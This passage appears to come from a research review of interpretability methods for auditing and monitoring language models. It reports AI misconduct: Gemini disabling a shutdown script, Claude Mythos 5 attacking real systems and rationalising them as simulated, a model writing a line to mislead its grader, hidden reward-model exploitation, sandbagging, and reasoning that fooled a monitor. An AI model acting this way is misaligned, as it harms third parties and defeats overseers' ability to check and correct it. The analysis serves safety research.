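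Their result suggests that bad labels explain much of the SAEs' poor performance. But keeping only the best matches also helps SAEs, because it excludes concepts for which the dictionary has no good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, and think this damage makes steering less useful in products.

Prompting has an advantage in such a comparison because Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions. A developer who wants answers about baseball should use a prompt. But safety researchers may want to change something about a model that instructions can't easily change. For example, telling a model that it isn't being tested might only make it more suspicious.

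### Detecting a known concept and discovering an unexpected one

The DeepMind team still values SAEs for discovering the unexpected, but not for detecting concepts researchers can already name. For a named concept, researchers can collect examples and train a probe on them, which searches for the direction that best detects it. An SAE learns its directions before anyone has chosen a concept to look for, so it may not have one that detects that concept well. For the same reason, it can reveal patterns that nobody thought to label.

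In the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones and found that one responded to question marks. Every harmful prompt was an instruction, but some harmless ones were questions, so a classifier could have scored well from the punctuation alone. The team removed this and other accidental differences before its main comparison, so the SAE contributed to the ordinary probe's excellent score.

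The team wasn't sure it would ever have noticed the problem using only ordinary probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using SAEs. One way is to run an ordinary probe over a large body of text and read the passages it scores highest. An SAE search may also miss a lot. In an artificial test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), where the true features were known in advance, SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

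### Four teams and a hidden objective

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has unwanted goals or behaviours, which makes it a natural setting for this kind of discovery. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a secret objective and asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of these graders, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases, and it went on to exploit the rest too. This is good evidence that it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, not just a set of separate habits. The researchers also trained it to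 hide this aim when people asked about it.

The teams knew nothing about the objective or the training. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using a mixture of SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so this result is not clear evidence for interpretability. Anyone with the data could search it for the right words and find the biases described in plain English, without examining any activations. The teams also had different members, and there was only one model. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with less access. A better design would give some teams only the data and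 others only the weights, and repeat the game on many models.

The game is difficult to repeat with people, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one hidden behaviour, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It won if any of its ten final guesses was right. It tried 16 times on each model, for 896 attempts per tool.

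With chat alone, the investigator won 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second language model to write many varied prompts. The investigator won 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had the tested model continue raw text outside the chat format. It won 53.2% of the time when the tool had the tested model write the user's next message, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the first words of the tested model's answer. When the investigator had to use these techniques without the second model, it did no better than with chat alone.

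White-box tools raised the average success rate in only one of the four groups of models, from 40.2% to 46.9%. The models in that group had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the tougher training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points. The worst tool, a steering vector meant to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads.

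The comparison isn't quite fair to the white-box tools. The investigator could write 25,000 tokens, but this limit didn't count the tools' output, including the second model's prompts and the replies to them. On the other hand, it didn't count the computation used to train an SAE either. The investigator may also have caused some of the failures. SAE features for one model referred to the format of programming competitions, a strong hint that the model had cheated on coding tests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have followed up on the hint.

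*How to train your model organism* uses a stricter budget, in which each request to a white-box tool uses up two of the auditor's 15 turns. It planted biases in models that handle clinical questions. Among the models with a gender bias, one tool that reads activations revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of their original chat quality, with a correlation of −0.40. For race bias, the relevant factor was accuracy on the task used in training, and the tool revealed more in more accurate models. If careful training hides a behaviour better in even some cases, tools that have worked on clumsily altered models may work less well on a frontier model.

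### When a model explains itself

Sometimes reading what a model wrote is enough to explain its behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found this when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. Gemini was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had to request each new one. A message then warned that requesting the next problem would shut it down before it had finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, which would be alarming in a more powerful system.

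White-box methods take a lot of resources to apply to a model of that size, so the team started by reading Gemini's chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time, and the team ended the investigation without using white-box methods.

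This example strongly supports Segerie's argument. The explanation led to a clear prediction, and a simple experiment confirmed it. Gemini might still have some weak preference for staying on that a clear order overrides, but developers learned from the experiment how to prevent the behaviour. However, the explanation was easy to find only because Gemini's written reasoning was informative.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Each rule used one to four of the facts. They also trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully and a third to give false explanations that cited the wrong facts. The rest had no training in giving explanations. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted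 90 others. In some conditions, it also saw the model's explanations or the output of one white-box tool.

| What the agent saw | No trained explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
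| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. Asking the models worked at least as well as any white-box tool when they told the truth, and relevance patching gave the largest gain when they didn't. Relevance patching is a gradient method, which estimates how much a model's answer would change if each part of the input changed slightly. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the SAE output carried almost no information about which facts mattered to the decision. An automated search by Claude Code, which tried 78 variations over about 25 hours, improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points.

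*Pando* also gives a mathematical limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next answer, beyond what the agent can already get from the decisions and explanations. If the tool only repeats what is in the transcript, I is zero and even a perfect investigator gains nothing. Otherwise, a tool with very little new information could still help, because the limit allows a gain of 5 points once I reaches 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits). The formula is most useful for stating exactly when Segerie's objection is right.

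Relevance patching's advantage may come partly from the experiment's design, because the agent couldn't choose which decisions to see. A black-box tester could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision flips, which would reveal much of what a gradient estimates. If running the model takes little compute, this kind of testing may be enough.

The rules in *Pando* are artificial, but Karvonen and colleagues' negative result with changed prompts concerned behaviour that nobody had planted. They tested NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games with specially trained models. In the changed-prompt test, they failed even when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent making the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

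The tools changed the agent's answers, but the cases where they misled it cancelled out the improvements. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but didn't connect them. NLA text explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that alter activations, because using them could come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. Their negative result therefore applies only to reading activations, since they didn't test steering.

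### What it costs to watch every conversation

A company may audit a model a few times, but a monitor has to check every conversation, so the monitor's price matters much more. The company can pay for a second language model to read each one, or it can attach a probe to the activations that the monitored model computes anyway.

A linear probe needs far less computation than a language model used as a monitor. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads, so a monitor with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion. A linear probe on an activation with 4,000 numbers needs about 8,000, which is two million times fewer. Collecting examples and handling the activations add to the work of using a probe, but by far less than that factor.

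Probes can also be about as accurate as language models, at least for simple properties. In AxBench, an ordinary probe trained on only 144 examples per concept scored 0.940 at detecting concepts, while a prompted language model scored 0.929. That small lead shouldn't count for much, because a method based on counting words scored 0.914 on the same task. The DeepMind probe's near-perfect score on unfamiliar jailbreaks is better evidence, although that test had no language-model monitor for comparison. But a language model can follow a new written policy without any labelled examples, and it can give reasons that a person can check.

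In January 2026, Google DeepMind described probes for detecting attempts to use Gemini in cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did poorly on very long ones until the researchers changed how the probes combined scores across tokens. Pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave the best balance between accuracy and compute.

A made-up example shows why the two work well together. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 10,000 conversations, and fewer than one in a hundred of those would be harmful. No company could ban users on that basis. But a language model could read those 10,000 for about 1% of the cost of reading all million, and dismiss most of the false alarms.

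Measuring added value means comparing methods that use the same resources, so monitoring that needs few resources is probably the clearest case in which access to a model's internals helps. But such monitoring requires very little understanding of the model, so it supports the practical value of that access much more than the idea that developers need to explain how their models work.

### Where internal access has helped

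White-box tools also help more when testers have few observations of a model. In *Pando*, relevance patching improved predictions by almost 5 points when the agent saw ten decisions from models without trained explanations. When it saw only three, the gain was about 10 points, and it was just as large for models that gave false explanations. Zhong and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as the agent saw more decisions. Testers can usually run a model thousands of times, but they have few observations when an AI agent does something harmful once, late in a long session, and nobody can reproduce it.

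White-box tools can also give an investigator a lead they wouldn't have thought of. One behaviour in *AuditBench* is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses only when it discusses specific laws. On a model trained with invented documents, the investigator uncovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator succeeded in 8 attempts, and with activation oracles in 14. But the investigator succeeded in 15 with either of two black-box tools, so looking inside helped but wasn't necessary.

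None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The tool that had the model write users' messages did help, because the model kept writing as users who worked at Anthropic. So different tools find different behaviours, and it makes sense for a company to use several. *AuditBench* gave its investigator one extra tool at a time, so it doesn't show how much a white-box tool would add to the best black-box ones.

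Testers need internal access most when a model can control the behaviour they are measuring. *AuditBench* mentions a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. That result doesn't prove that interpretability would have succeeded. A result from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more encouraging, because a steering vector against evaluation awareness exposed misbehaviour that the usual tests had missed. To measure the vector's added value, Anthropic would have to compare it with more realistic tests built on the same budget.

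## Interpretability in the assessment of released frontier models

In an experiment with planted behaviours, researchers can check a tool's findings against what was planted. It is harder to tell whether a tool helped when a company assesses a model it is about to release, because nobody knows whether there is anything to find. A system card is the report on safety and capabilities that a company publishes with a model. Anthropic first included tools from mechanistic interpretability in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

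### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic's alignment tests put a model in invented situations where it could do something harmful. In one, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

Sonnet 4.5's 0% rate of misbehaviour was open to doubt because the model often wrote in the transcripts that it seemed to be in a test. But a model might notice a test and behave well for other reasons. To find out whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, researchers had to alter that recognition and see whether the behaviour changed.

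According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's researchers found features that became active when the model read the blackmail emails and seemed to represent how artificial the emails were. When the researchers subtracted the steering vector for evaluation awareness, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Training had probably improved its behaviour somewhat, but by less than the 0% rate suggested.

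In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the model's improvement was real, using no evidence from inside the model. The model also did better on some tests that gave it so little context that it couldn't know they were tests, because it could easily have met the same situations in ordinary use.

The steering might have created the misbehaviour rather than uncovered it. Any large change to a model's activations can damage it, and a damaged model may do harmful things for reasons unrelated to whether it recognises a test. The vector may also have represented more than the recognition that a scenario is a test. A prompt about being tested probably makes a model more careful as well as more suspicious, so subtracting the vector could directly remove some of that care. The model would then blackmail Kyle more often even if it was as sure as before that Kyle was fictional.

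To check whether steering causes misbehaviour by damaging the model, researchers subtract control vectors of the same size, such as random ones, and see whether misbehaviour rises by as much. With Sonnet 4.5, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without producing blackmail, which makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have produced it. But a random vector wouldn't remove carefulness, so random vectors can't be used to test whether the original vector did. A better check would be to make the scenario more realistic, without steering, and see whether the misbehaviour still appears.

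Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did part of this check on Claude Opus 4.6, using an NLA to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. Steering against evaluation awareness reduced these signs on all six evaluations they tried, and steering towards it increased them. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed the same, although several differences were small enough to be noise. Vectors of this kind therefore seem to change roughly what researchers intend. But these experiments measured awareness, so they don't show that the extra misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 came from awareness alone.

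The 8% is also a poor estimate of how often the released model misbehaves, because it depends on how strongly the researchers steered the model, and few users will ever give Claude evidence of an engineer's affair. It was useful as a warning that the 0% couldn't be trusted.

Anthropic subtracted the vector only during testing, which corrected the measurement but left customers with a model that had the same weights and tendencies. To change those tendencies, developers would have to train the model differently, and they can't tell from the vector which part of the training to change. They could instead add the vector to the released model, so that it always treats its situation as a test. This might prevent blackmail, but it would be a bad idea if the model is more reckless with people and systems it treats as fictional, which is roughly what happened in the incidents of 2026.

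Anthropic made the clearest decision about these tests with its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It withheld the full results of a test suite that included blackmail, according to a passage of the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Haiku had often written that it recognised the scenarios, as Sonnet had, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so. The decision was sensible, but it relied mainly on what the model wrote, so Anthropic might well have made it without interpretability.

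Later models recognise tests too. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

To use a steering vector, researchers need to suspect something first. An NLA can also give them something to suspect.

The first of its two models, the verbaliser, starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers give it a prompt asking for a description of an activation, and insert the activation itself where one token's numbers would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs. The second model, the reconstructor, is another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the verbaliser's text and tries to produce the original list of numbers. Training reduces the average of

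error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns this as an ordinary prediction task. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

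The NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where a reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers now first train both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. To check whether the models were using a private code, they shuffled the points in the finished descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

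The summaries also introduce a bias. The researchers asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read each text, a prompt they admit "deliberately leads the witness". The verbaliser therefore learned to write as if describing thoughts before it had learned much about activations, so its descriptions can sound like insights into the model's mind even when they are wrong.

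### What the Opus 4.6 audit found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation about suicide and self-harm, the model replied in Russian. The user's mention of vodka probably didn't cause this, because the NLA text referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other conversations, with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the NLA text mentioned the language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

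The model seemed to treat the user as "really" a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

This is probably the best result of the audit, because it led to a fact that people could check without trusting the NLA. An engineer could have found the faulty examples by searching for English prompts with answers in other languages, but would first have needed a reason to suspect the data. A developer can remove examples like these before training the final model, and counting language switches before and after would show whether the removal worked. However, answering in the wrong language is mainly a quality problem rather than a safety problem.

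The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't put into words. The model declined to blackmail Kyle when it had the chance. In one transcript, its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA text described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model judge whether any description showed awareness of a test.

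Awareness of being tested appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The technology site Noqta reports a rate of about 16% on a test of destructive coding. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, by Philipp Dubach, reports 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

Checking 50 tokens makes the measure sensitive to false alarms. If a fraction p of descriptions wrongly mention a test, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake is

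1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

An error rate of one description in 200 would therefore flag 22% of transcripts. The low rate in real conversations is reassuring because it implies that false alarms there are rarer than about one in 5,000. They could still be more common on benchmarks, where the text looks more like a test even if the model hasn't concluded that it is one. The researchers tried to exclude descriptions that only mentioned the format of a task, and their judge agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 descriptions.

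The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less than the researchers found by reading what the model wrote. The model stated its suspicion in a small part of a very long response, and most of the 50 tokens came from other parts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the numbers to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model thinks it is in a test.

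They also acknowledge that a probe, or a follow-up question to the model, might detect the same thing. A follow-up question can prompt the model to notice clues it had ignored, and a deceptive model can answer it dishonestly. These are good reasons to want a white-box measure, but they don't show that this one is better.

### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether NLAs would help find a planted hidden goal. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that, like the model in the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, had been trained to exploit supposed biases in the automatic graders of its answers. The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, and noticing that the model put chocolate in too many recipes was not enough.

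According to Noqta, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, while agents without one succeeded in under 3%. SAEs didn't reliably help. The NLA agents could succeed without access to the training data, which earlier investigators had needed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA text that linked this behavior to known biases in reward models.

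NLAs improved the agents' success rate fourfold, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit would help, although someone would have to recognise the correct report among the results. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 72% at a success rate of 12% per attempt, compared with 26% at a rate of 3%.

The researchers also had the advantage of earlier work, which had found a feature for reward-model bias at the layer where they trained the NLA. NLAs trained at a later layer produced text about some of the individual biases but never about the idea that connected them. In a real audit of an unfamiliar model, nobody would know in advance which layer to choose, and training NLAs for several layers would multiply the compute needed.

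Simple text search worked well when the agent looked in the right place. Agents that had only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented research almost immediately, and an NLA did not help them further. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from post-training and searched mostly there. A company auditing its own model has the data, so for this goal, telling the agent to search the pretraining text might have helped more than an NLA.

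### Descriptions that are false

NLA descriptions often contain false details. When the researchers gave an NLA a passage about Korean historical records, its description got the subject right but wrongly listed the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* (the annals of a Korean dynasty) as mentioned in the text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

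The reconstructor provides another weak check. If a claim describes something in the activation, deleting it from the text should make the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

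All these checks concern claims about the text the model was reading, which people can compare with the text, but they can't check a claim like "the model suspects a test" this way. An NLA that is reliable about themes might be equally reliable about suspicions, or less so. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may infer what a model in that situation would plausibly think and report this as if it came from the activation.

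### Claude's attacks on real systems

This became a practical problem in 2026, when Anthropic needed to know what Claude had believed during several cyberattacks. Each attack happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and Claude used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

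Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described them as closer to operational failures, since Claude had regularly written that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic conceded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it shouldn't have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. It now thought that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

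Investigators used both black-box and white-box methods on the Mythos 5 transcript:

| What the investigators did | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared how Claude judged the output of its tools during the attack and in isolation | Black-box | It treated 1% as signs of the real internet during the attack, and 79% in isolation |
| Added signs that the target was real, just before Claude committed to the upload | Black-box | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside its limits about as often (45%) |
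| Told Claude that its answer would stay private | Black-box | It admitted possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13% |
| Looked for words of doubt with the template lens | White-box | Signs of doubt at 11.6% of tokens where Claude called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a matched control |
| Searched NLA text for signs that the environment was real | White-box | Found in 44 of the 234 actions where Claude called it simulated (19%) |
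| Searched NLA text for rationalisation in answers claiming no harm | White-box | Found in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |

The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps".

The black-box results are much stronger. Claude could recognise each piece of evidence when shown it separately, so lack of ability doesn't explain its mistake. Adding signs that the environment was real changed Claude's statements far more than its actions. It stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when the investigators added a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet.

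The white-box results support the same conclusion but are easy to explain in other ways. The word "real" is common, and an NLA might describe "a real Stripe Checkout page" even if the model did not represent the payment page as either real or simulated. Anthropic could test this by running the same search on exercises that are simulated. If "real" appears in 19% of those actions too, the finding has no value as evidence. Anthropic recognises a similar problem with the signs of rationalisation. Claude was writing an argument for carrying on, so an NLA that mentioned "building a justification for continuing" may only have described the text.

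Anthropic did include a comparison in another case, where an unreleased research model had broken into an unrelated company's systems. Investigators asked the model whether it would continue if it knew the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said no, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. NLA text showed stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable signs in answers where the model did stop, but this question produced only 15 of them. If about 5% of answers showed the signs regardless of whether the model stopped, there would be a roughly even chance of finding none in 15. The comparison is therefore weak unless the other questions supplied many more answers where the model stopped.

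Anthropic called the white-box evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own, and said it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them. So interpretability contributed slightly to the revised account, and Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion from the replays.

Activations played little part in the decisions that followed. Anthropic added a test in which the exercise was misconfigured and had no legitimate solution, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%, but only in runs where it said the environment was fake, which this time was true. The most useful finding about causes came from a training experiment. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic had left out some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. A version trained on a broader set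 of these tasks scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 (lower is better).

The incidents did lead Anthropic to raise its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating three weeks later.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agents created fake online identities and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according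 to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

People hope interpretability can answer this kind of question. Anthropic can examine its own model's activations, and it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing this incident in depth. But its September assessment covered only the other incidents and left this one for later.

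### Internal signals in released products

Blocking misuse is a more routine use of a model's internals, and may do more for users' safety. Claude Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic tested them on three of its incident transcripts and found they would have stopped all three within the first 7,000 tokens. It also collected what it calls "probe classifier scores" for the models' actions alone, which suggests that part of the system reads activations. More than 40% of turns were flagged in each transcript, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session.

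These classifiers detect offensive hacking regardless of who wants it, and they flagged many turns from before Claude reached the internet. They would also block the legitimate exercise, which is why Anthropic turns them off for cybersecurity evaluations. They can therefore make a released product safer without showing whether its model is misaligned. Google DeepMind's Gemini probes, which detect cyberattacks, serve a similar purpose. Goodfire, which OpenAI appointed as an outside assessor, may reveal more about alignment, depending on what it finds.

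It is harder to show that interpretability made a model safer. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used interpretability tools and found signs that the model was concealing some of its cheating. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that the final version failed 0.8% of the time on a test of destructive actions, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview is safer by that measure, but Anthropic changed many things between the two models, and there is no version of Mythos Preview developed without interpretability to compare it with.

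### When written reasoning reveals less

Demand for white-box methods is rising because developers may be learning less from models' chains of thought than they used to, as suggested by the findings Lindsey cited on Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning. A model that can work out several steps in its activations may not write them down, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

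In one training task, Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". It wrote no explanation, but the NLA text described the line as a way to mislead the grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same kind of omission in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then steered the model as they had with the rhyming couplet, this time editing the NLA text to say that even numbers were penalised. Odd answers became much more common. Steering with a random vector had a smaller effect, which is good evidence that the NLA had described something that influenced the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and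 they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 attack. With Claude's reasoning included, it flagged about 1% of actions, because Claude's claims about a simulation persuaded it that nothing was wrong. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The effect of the reasoning can be written as

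change in detection = share flagged with reasoning − share flagged without it

which is about −49 percentage points here. The opposite happened with the unreleased research model. The monitor caught that attack only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it, and it flagged none of the model's actions by themselves.

A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without it, and investigate whenever either run raises an alarm. This would have caught both attacks and requires no access to activations. But it takes about twice the compute, and if the model no longer writes down what it is doing, it would miss an attack that looks innocent from the actions alone. A reliable white-box monitor would add the most in that case.

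NLAs currently take too much compute for this job. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The unreleased research model generated around 50,000 tokens on the single question of whether the internet was real, and describing them all would take 25 million tokens. Investigators therefore have to choose which passages to examine, and they have fewer clues about where to look when a model writes less about its plans.

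## Using interpretability to shape what a model learns

The most direct way to use interpretability to make a model safer is to change what the model learns. Even a perfect monitor doesn't change a model's tendencies, and neither did the steering vector that Anthropic used in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers already try to shape what a model learns, mostly by trial and error. They choose data and rewards, train the model, test it, find a problem such as flattery, adjust something and train again. This is difficult partly because models learn more from every training example than anyone intended. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to see what a model would learn from each example, and then choosing which parts to keep. The company calls this intentional design, and its *Our Series B* describes it as the first pillar of its work.

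### Learning maths without the pirate

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at arithmetic, but the available text shows someone doing sums while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate all the time.

At each training step, a gradient is computed for the model's weights. It gives how fast the prediction error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and the weights are then adjusted to reduce the error. The gradient combines the effects of the maths and the accent without labelling either.

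Goodfire separates them with a sparse autoencoder, whose features do have labels. For each feature, it measures how far the gradient points along the feature's direction at each token, multiplies this by how active the feature is there, and averages over the text:

attribution of feature i = average over tokens of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the feature's activity, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient of the error with respect to the activation at that token. If a pirate feature has an activity of 3 and dᵢ · g is −0.2, the product is −0.6. The negative sign means a stronger pirate feature would reduce the error, so training on this text would tend to strengthen it.

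In Goodfire's example, the list includes maths, pirate speech, encouraging language and a feature for "transitional phrases beginning with So". A developer could keep the maths and drop the rest, or even reverse the pirate part so that pirate texts teach the model not to talk like a pirate. Goodfire also imagines a second language model reading such a list for every training example and deciding what to keep, according to written principles. Goodfire admits that the current way of splitting up gradients is "somewhat hacky".

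The obvious way to drop the accent is to delete the pirate direction from the gradient:

g′ = g − (g · d) d

where d has length 1. According to Goodfire, this eventually fails. The training text is still full of pirate words, so a model that predicts them still makes smaller errors. The deletion blocks one way of learning the style, but gradient descent can adjust billions of weights and finds another. Goodfire calls this mistake "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. It prefers methods that change the training problem so that the model gains nothing by learning the accent.

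Goodfire concedes that a developer could also solve the pirate problem without interpretability, by having another model rewrite the sums in plain English. Its method would be more valuable when developers don't know which part of the data causes the bad habit, and so can't write a clean version.

### Removing a concept or supplying it

Goodfire drew on two earlier methods that intervene on activations during training. The first, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) (Casademunt et al., 2025), deletes chosen concept directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without using those concepts.

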